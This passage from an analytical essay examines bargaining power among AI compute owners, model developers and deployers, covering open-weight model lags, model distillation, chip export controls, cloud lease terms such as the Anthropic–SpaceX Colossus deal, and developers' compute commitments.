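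The test shows a very large difference between two generations of models under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the older model has no chance of success. Ten failures in a row, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once in 50 runs at $168 each, a success would cost $8,400 on average, which is trivial for anyone who owns a data centre. The test also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

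AISI and the security firm Irregular measured the cost per success on sets of difficult challenges as the budget grew. The cost was high at small budgets, because the models rarely finished, and then fell. Beyond a certain point it rose again, because the extra money went into runs where the model had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it could not solve. On an easier simulated network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Performance there was still rising with inference compute, so more compute does make up for a weaker model on a task like that.

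Thresholds can also appear when a model's skills improve only gradually. Suppose a job has 30 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 74% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 4%. The second model needs about 24 attempts per success, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. At 50% per step, it would need about a billion. A similar effect may explain the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two groups of short tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, but it also solved a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. It still failed against fully hardened targets.

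### Leverage by degrees and leverage in steps

A supply of chips is easy to divide, and the chips are mostly interchangeable. If a compute owner withholds a tenth of a developer's chips, the developer can drop its least valuable work, run its experiments more slowly or rent replacements from several suppliers. The more chips the owner withholds, the more the developer loses and the more leverage the owner has. But a developer needs some minimum amount of compute to serve customers and train a competitive model, and it could fall below that minimum if it lost nearly all its chips at once, as Larch risked when Pylon threatened to end its contract.

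A better model gives its developer much more leverage over some customers than others. Tiller, the invented bank, can choose from several models for its loan checks. Suppose it also wants an AI system to find weaknesses in a well-protected network, and only one developer sells a model that can do this. Tiller could spend ten times as much on an older model and still find nothing. The developer can then charge far more than the extra compute would have cost, up to whatever the result is worth to Tiller.

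This leverage can disappear suddenly, because Tiller can compare prices again once a second developer's model passes the same threshold. AISI has so far published results on its hardest network only for OpenAI's models, so people outside the other companies can't be sure that only OpenAI has passed it. Such leads also may not last long. On a set of narrower security tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

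Whether four months is a long wait depends on which models the customer's opponents can use. A bank that wants to strengthen its network before anyone attacks it with the new model cannot safely wait for a cheaper one unless the developer withholds the new model from everyone and nobody steals it.

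## The argument that owners of compute will dominate

Many customers can wait four months for a cheaper model as good as today's best, but they can't run it without chips. The argument that compute owners will dominate starts from this difference and depends on four premises.

1. Models of nearly equal quality become available to many organisations.
2. The amount of work AI does depends on how much compute is running it.
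3. Nobody can add much compute quickly.
4. The owner of the compute can decide what runs on it, or refuse to supply it.

If all four are true, a compute owner that can't agree on terms with a developer can run another model, but the developer can't get chips elsewhere. Larch, the invented developer, would have to accept Pylon's terms even if its model were slightly better than everyone else's.

### Who makes the argument

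Lennart Heim defends the first two premises in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025). He expected Chinese developers to match American models that year but thought this would matter less than people feared. He argues that the number of AI systems an economy can run depends on its compute, so a country with ten times as much compute can put ten times as many systems to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research. A country short of chips can still train a frontier model, because training takes only a fraction of a large developer's compute, but it can't run many copies of the model, and each copy costs more to run.

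His argument is about countries. The American government can act for the whole country when it bans chip exports, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft each control only their own chips and compete for the same customers. The argument therefore relies much more heavily on the fourth premise when it is applied to companies.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the big cloud companies gain whichever way the technology develops. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs them less to produce, and cheaper answers should increase demand. Either way, part of what people pay for ChatGPT goes to whoever runs the computers. Microsoft, Google and Meta also benefit from cheap, interchangeable models because they already have the customers, through office software, search and advertising.

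The scarcity argument supports the claim that compute owners will have leverage. The efficiency argument shows only that cloud companies would make money, because a customer with plenty of chips to choose from can refuse any one company's terms. The advantage in reaching customers doesn't come from owning chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, lacks this advantage, and the AI Now Institute describes it as heavily indebted and almost entirely dependent on large buyers such as Microsoft.

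The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also believes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". But its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even while stealing American methods and model weights. In that scenario, compute matters partly because it keeps the best model ahead, which is in some tension with the first premise, that models will stay nearly equal. If more compute reliably produces better models, a developer that rents a great deal of it may end up with a model that the compute's owners can't get elsewhere.

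### How far behind the available models are

Open-weight models are the clearest test of the first premise, since any compute owner can run them without asking the developer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of overall capability between January and May 2026. That gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at about three months.

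The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual reasoning test involving furniture assembly. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for narrow security tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and a slightly longer one for multi-step attacks (quoted in Import AI, 2026). CAISI, the American government's testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

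Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. A compute owner deciding whether it could do without a leading developer should therefore plan for the longer lag.

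*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models and between 4.8 and 6 months for agents, and the paper concludes that the time halves with each generation. This measure is generous to open models, because the closed developers had released better models by the time the open ones caught up. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 beats it on their tests.

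The formula for effective compute gives how much compute an owner needs to offset a lag. If software efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, an owner running a model four months behind needs 1.4 to 2.2 times the compute, and one running a model eight months behind needs 2.1 to 4.6 times. A large owner could supply the first multiple for most purposes and the second for a few, but neither helps with a task that the older model can't do at all.

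### Copying a model from its answers

Followers stay this close partly by training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up this way. Such a developer needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to other models, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude.

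Smaller copies of a model lose more of its ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest, while a copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Copies may also do well on the tests their makers targeted but worse on other tasks. In his analysis, Anson Ho guesses that copying reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold. He adds that a follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

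Heim agrees that copying matters. In an article that SemiWiki reproduces, he said he would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models without it. But this means the first premise, which is meant to show that developers have less leverage, depends on those developers' choices. A developer that sold its best model only to chosen customers, or to nobody, would cut off the supply of answers to copy, though it would lose the revenue from everyone else.

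### China as a test case

Chinese developers are a good test of the argument because they have strong models and little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Heim's 2025 figures were 77% for the United States and 12% for China, which is a ratio of about six, not the ten in his text. By Epoch AI's estimates, however, the five largest American owners alone had about 13 times as much compute as Chinese companies.

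Spending is just as uneven. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

If Heim is right, such a country should have competitive models but struggle to run them widely. The models did arrive, though later than he expected. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did much worse at exploiting software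 flaws, though CAISI cautions that its estimate rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. Chinese models seem close enough for most office work and programming, but further behind on the hardest security tasks.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim treated whether China could run its models at scale as an open question. Moonshot and Z.ai partly got around this problem by publishing their weights so that others with more chips could run the models. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI handled for outside programs at the end of March. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says that use of open-weight models surged in one quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive".

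This is roughly what the argument for compute owners predicts. Moonshot can train a model that many Americans want to use, but much of the time, companies with chips run it and collect the payments.

The Chinese case also shows that the power to withhold chips can be limited. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, yet Chinese developers are still only some months behind. They bought weaker chips designed to comply with the rules, and rented or smuggled others. Heim estimates that a front company deceived the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC into making Huawei enough chip parts to provide the computing power of about a million H100s. After official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia within about a year as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Export controls raised costs and slowed Chinese developers down, but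 given a year or more, they found partial substitutes.

### How much of the compute does AI work

Most AI chips were not running AI workers for leading developers, although Heim's comparison suggests that every chip could be running another one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of that.

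Epoch AI published more detailed estimates of how much compute developers use in September. The table compares them with what the parent companies owned, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The ranges in brackets should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.58 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 1.00 (0.6 to 1.6) |
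| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 (0.8 to 1.7) |
| SpaceX | about 0.55 at its Memphis sites | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) |

The central estimates of how many chips the five developers used add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the 16 million chips that were running if new chips take three months to start work. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used just over half.

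Google and Meta use many of the other chips to choose advertisements and posts, and outside analysts thought that this work took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Others serve cloud customers, run open-weight models, or are used for work on images, biology and robotics. An owner that wants to use all its chips for one AI model has to give up a profitable business.

Such a reserve could be large. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, 3.4 times as much compute as Anthropic used. By the same formula, that advantage would offset a lead of about 13 months if software efficiency triples each year, or six months if it improves tenfold. But to use all of its compute this way, Google would have to turn away every cloud customer and switch off its advertising systems. Although Google owned a quarter of the world's total compute, its own developer, DeepMind, still had only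 about a third more than Anthropic and slightly less than OpenAI.

Heim's premise also holds best for work that divides easily, such as a bank's loan checks. In research, the gain from adding AI workers depends on whether they have useful experiments to run, and those experiments need chips too.

### How quickly compute can grow

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the supply does not appear to be fixed. If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI roughly expects, chipmakers will have sold about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

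OpenAI's compute, however, quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks the industry could do that only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

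So the third premise should become more accurate over the next few years. An expanding developer can still outbid advertisers, smaller developers and other renters for existing chips, but the total supply is close to fixed over a few weeks or months. Installation has become faster, and CoreWeave cut the time between delivery and first use from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. But faster installation helps only if manufacturers have already made the chips and there is electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them.

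### Why several owners may be no safer than one

The most serious objection to the argument is that no single owner can cut off a developer's compute while others are willing to supply it. Even Google, the largest owner, is far from a monopoly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Although their combined share is growing, the five compete with one another and with smaller clouds.

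Developers use the competition among compute owners by buying from several of them. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft for compute and has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and in the spring of 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX within a few weeks of each other.

But competition among compute owners protects a developer only if other owners have spare capacity. If an owner took 500,000 H100-equivalents away from Anthropic, it would lose about two fifths of what it used at the end of 2025. If 10% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents were idle, other clouds could offer 1.6 million and Anthropic could move. If only 1% were idle, they could offer 160,000, and Anthropic would have to persuade other renters to give up 340,000 more or wait for new capacity. This shortage could occur without any collusion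 between owners if nearly all their chips were already in use.

Rental prices give some idea of how much spare compute there was in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September, even the H100, a chip from 2022, cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Buyers who couldn't get newer chips were bidding for old ones, which normally lose value. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

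Such figures are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the typical advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, nearly 30% more than renters paid in one index of actual deals. Still, high prices suggest that a renter that lost its chips would have trouble replacing them.

Rental prices then fell within weeks. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese news post, gives Ornn's figures for late November. The price of the newer B200 chip had fallen 9% from its peak on 8 November to $9.07 an hour, and the price of the H200 had fallen 16% from its peak to $6.53. Both still cost over a third more than in early September.

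SpaceX had been charging renters of small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips about $15 an hour per chip. It cut this to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid. Small renters had paid the premium because they had no alternative, and the cut removed most of it.

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. This time SpaceX had to look for a new customer, and it began offering the chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current market price. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, expects more chips to come onto the market, partly because new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free some for American developers.

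It is too early to call this a glut. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that by 28 November the B200 had recovered to $9.52, while the more powerful B300 was still falling. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said the same day that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is selling both, so he has a reason to deny that prices are falling. But if he is right, a bank that runs an open-weight model on a few hundred chips can already shop around, while a developer that needs tens of thousands in one place still can't.

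An owner can withhold chips only if its contracts allow it, and even in a shortage it gains little by doing so unless it has another use for them. Google can pass its chips to DeepMind, and SpaceX can use its chips for its own models. CoreWeave has no frontier model, but it can find another tenant, or host an open-weight model like Kimi K3 and sell its output. The better open-weight models are, the less an owner like CoreWeave loses when a developer leaves.

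## Owning chips and renting them

A company that rents out its chips can go years with no say over what runs on them. "Having compute" can mean holding any of four rights, and each may belong to a different company.

The company with *title*, or legal ownership, can sell the chips or borrow against them, and it usually bears the loss when they fall in value. Whoever runs the data centre has *physical control* and can cut the power at any time. A contract gives the *right to use* the chips, normally for a fixed period. Whoever holds the *right to take capacity back* can end that use early, either by giving notice or because the user has stopped paying.

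Leverage over a tenant comes mostly from the right to take capacity back. Physical control of the chips is a poor substitute for that right, because an operator that locks out a paying tenant owes damages and frightens its other tenants. Threatening a lockout might still work if the tenant would go bankrupt before a court could hear the case.

Some of Anthropic's newest capacity splits these rights among several companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and electricity and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* examines one such lease, in which a separate financing company issued $34.5 billion of notes to pay for racks of chips, and the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover up to $29 billion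 of the investors' losses. Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks only if Anthropic defaults.

### The hold-up problem

Several cloud companies compete for the business of Larch, the invented developer, before it signs with one of them, Pylon. After signing, Larch spends $120 million adapting its software to Pylon's chips, work that is useless anywhere else. If the contract lets Pylon change the price, Pylon can now ask for an extra $9 million a month for a year. Larch would rather pay that $108 million than spend another $120 million on moving. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*, in which one party makes an investment that is worth much less without its partner, and the partner can then demand part of the investment's value.

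Larch can squeeze Pylon too. Suppose Pylon builds a campus to Larch's design, expecting $100 million a month in rent, and the next-best tenant would pay only $70 million. Once the campus is finished, Larch can threaten to leave unless Pylon cuts the rent to $75 million. Pylon does better to accept, even if it never recovers what it spent on construction.

A party that expects this will invest less or ask for protection before investing. A long contract with minimum payments protects the owner, and one that doesn't let the owner recall the chips protects the developer. Developers can also make their software easier to move. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years on a system that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across several clouds, which makes any one supplier easier to replace.

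### The Colossus lease

In early 2026 Anthropic needed chips quickly. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute", which had led to unpopular limits on customers' use.

SpaceX had a large data centre to spare, Colossus 1. It contained several generations of chips, which made it inefficient for training, where thousands of chips must work in step. As Tom's Hardware explains, mixing generations matters much less when the chips process separate customer requests. Musk said SpaceX had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2.

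Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s and that the whole deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

SpaceX's June prospectus gave the capacity as about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the price at three to four times the market rate. That multiple looks too high as an average, because an H100 rented for about $2.70 an hour in early August and some of the chips in the deal were newer, more expensive models. Still, Anthropic probably paid well above the market rate to get so many chips at once.

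PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that an emergency move off Colossus would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reworked software and slower service. That equals between two and four months' rent under the original deal and is a rough measure of SpaceX's leverage over Anthropic. The estimate assumes that Anthropic could find other chips, and it predates an October expansion that raised the rent to about two and a half times the original.

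SpaceX also has a lot to lose. It reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic, which would mean that Anthropic brings in more of SpaceX's revenue than the American government does. SpaceX's AI division made its first profit in the same quarter.

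### Can SpaceX take the chips back?

SemiAnalysis said the deal lets Musk's company recall the capacity at 90 days' notice. But according to SpaceX's May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." SpaceX can therefore recall the chips only by ending the agreement, which Anthropic can also do at the same notice.

Musk added to the confusion later in May by calling the deal a 180-day lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point". The final prospectus, published in June, largely clears this up. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and ending the deal then required 90 days' notice, so it could end after about six months at the earliest.

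The terms changed again in the autumn. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the 90-day clause remained, but that neither side could use it until later. Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements, and neither side can cancel the first before January 2027 or the second before March. SpaceX therefore can't use the clause to get any of the chips back before about April, or all of them before the end of May.

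Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Euronews (2026) found no such condition in the press release and could not confirm that the contract has one. Once the fixed periods end, the ordinary termination clause lets SpaceX end the contract without giving a reason, so the right Musk described would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner than that clause allows.

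The short notice period suited SpaceX when chips were scarce. In June it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. By late November it was offering new renters a discount on the H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep.

SpaceX took a different risk in its deal with Google. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had to have the chips ready by the end of September. If it was more than a month late, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee. By then, SpaceX would already have paid for much of the equipment.

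### Google's long leases

In its July 2026 discussion, SemiAnalysis said that Google had less flexibility than SpaceX because it had leased out its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, for long terms with no right to take them back. The analysts thought this left Google DeepMind short of compute for training and drove away some of its top researchers.

Anthropic's filing partly supports the claim about the contracts. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the Google agreement runs to July 2033 and that Anthropic can leave only if Google fails to fix a serious breach. The terms he describes don't give Google a right to take the chips back. Anthropic warns in the filing that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", but companies write such warnings broadly, and this one might refer to new capacity rather than chips already under contract.

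Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different account in October. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports him saying that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing capacity, even when this limits cloud sales. The two accounts are compatible if the priority covers only chips that Google has not yet promised. Pichai also said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a lease signed in one year could restrict DeepMind well into the next.

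Whether DeepMind was short of compute depends on the comparison. At the end of 2025 it probably used slightly less than half of Google's compute, but still more than Anthropic used. Google's decision to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX suggests that it had few to spare, though it may want them for cloud customers. The evidence that the missing recall right caused researchers to leave is weaker, since it is only the analysts' opinion.

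Google had reason to accept inflexible leases, because each one helps its TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, to help sell TPUs. If SemiAnalysis is right about the contracts, Google owns a great many chips that it can't threaten to withdraw, so its leverage over Anthropic would come from the chips Anthropic wants next.

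### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a headline figure of $800 billion for Anthropic's chip contracts. Other counts from the same October filing range from $542 billion to $750 billion, mainly because they treat leases and future capacity differently. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing on 10 November put total commitments at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing.

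Some of the promises in these totals are much firmer than others. The table shows the main promises. For Google, it uses the higher minimum from an amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
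| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | The same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | The same, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | An estimate that depends on delivery, price and other conditions |
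| Anthropic Direct partners | $125.2 billion | five-year leases | Rent, not counting interest |

The SpaceX commitment is the least binding. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December 2026 to the end of May 2027, about 15% of the headline amount. The three big clouds can hold Anthropic to $276 billion, but Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity.

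Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing just to cover these bills, before it pays its staff. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion as of June, far less than it has committed to spend.

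Committing to too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Amodei has said that a company with too little capacity loses customers to rivals, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth case that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

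A minimum payment gives the supplier a legal claim, but that claim loses value if the customer runs out of money. Suppliers owed more than $100 billion each would have good reason to renegotiate rather than ruin Anthropic, and two of them are helping to finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered another $15 billion.

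This money partly aligns the suppliers' interests with Anthropic's, since a cloud provider that harmed Anthropic would also harm its own investment. It also lets them withhold funding as well as compute. Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is probably when Anthropic would need it most. Amazon's funding comes in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under their commercial agreements, which gives Anthropic another reason to expand on Amazon's machines. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap.

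### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI used to face a stricter version of this dependence. Microsoft was its main supplier and had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute, so OpenAI had to let Microsoft match a rival cloud's offer. Microsoft gave up this right in terms the two companies announced in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI signed a deal with Amazon in February 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Amazon now hosts OpenAI's models for its customers, as Microsoft does. This weakens Microsoft's position as both a supplier of chips and a seller of access to the models. But Microsoft can still run OpenAI's models on its own chips and keep all the revenue.

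Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents chips mostly through long-term contracts, so it keeps the chips it takes on in one year for several years and can't change suppliers quickly. These contracts prevent suppliers from suddenly taking the chips back, but they also commit OpenAI to paying for them during a glut.

### When two customers take most of the supply

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI, which started from a much higher level, has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year.

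In Epoch AI's example, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. Their share after t years is 20% × rᵗ, where r is the annual growth factor of their compute divided by that of the world's. Epoch AI used fourfold growth for the developers and threefold for the world, so r is 1.33 and their share reaches 80% after 4.8 years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year while theirs still quadruples, r is 1.6 and they reach 80% in under three years. If the world's grows 2.5-fold and theirs triples, r is 1.2 and it takes more than seven years.

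The real share will probably level off sooner. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. If they kept half of that for advertising and their own models, and Chinese companies kept their 5%, less than 80% would be left for everyone else. Epoch AI itself calls the calculation naive. But even with a much smaller share than 80%, the two developers could be the only customers able to fill a very large data centre at short notice.

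Small compute owners are the most vulnerable to losing a large customer. Suppose Anthropic uses 40% of the world's compute and rents 2% from one specialist cloud. If the deal ends, Anthropic loses a twentieth of its compute and the cloud loses all its income. The cloud's best alternative customer is OpenAI, which can make a low offer because it knows that hardly anyone else can take so much capacity. If Anthropic instead rented 12% of the world's compute from one supplier, it would lose nearly a third of its compute when the deal ended, and it could not easily replace those chips if most others were in use.

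Some clouds are already in the weaker position. The data-centre company Nscale had $103 billion of contracts in September 2026, 85% of them from Microsoft and Anthropic, according to a headline listed by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. Long contracts protect such an owner from an ordinary price squeeze, but not from a customer that can't pay. An owner with large debts also has less time to find a new customer. Musk says lenders have almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, since he presents SpaceX, with its rockets and satellites, as the safer company to rent from.

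When chips are scarce, an owner with only two developers as customers can still do well, because it can sell to whichever pays more. Its position worsens when both developers have enough chips, or when their own customers cut back at the same time. Google could then move its chips to DeepMind or to advertising, while a specialist cloud would have to persuade one of the same two developers to stay.

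## What deployers can bargain with while models are for sale

Most of the money that developers have promised to compute owners has to come from deployers, so deployers as a group have a great deal to withhold. A single deployer usually has much less to withhold, but it may have other things a developer wants, such as private data, its own customers or a licence to do regulated work. It may also have a second model it could switch to.

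### Revenue

A deployer can usually stop paying without breaking a contract. Kahn reports that usage fees from enterprise customers made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Losing a customer hurts Anthropic less if it can replace that revenue quickly.

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest averaged about 5% each. Nobody has confirmed who the two customers from 2025 were, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that offer their users models from several developers.

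If a developer's revenue grows by a fraction q each quarter, it makes up for losing a customer with a share s of that revenue in

3 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(1 + q) months.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. At that pace, it would make up for losing a customer that provides 5% of its revenue in less than two weeks, and for losing all five of its largest customers in ten weeks. If growth fell to 5% a quarter, replacing the one customer's revenue would take about three months, and replacing that of all five would take nearly a year and a half. While chips are scarce, a departing customer also frees capacity that the developer can sell to someone else.

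This assumes that everyone else keeps buying more. The research site Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total. If many of them held back at once, there would be little growth to cover the loss. Some have reason to hold back. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes "sticker shock" among American companies and cites a Bain survey in which 40% of nearly 1,000 firms reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

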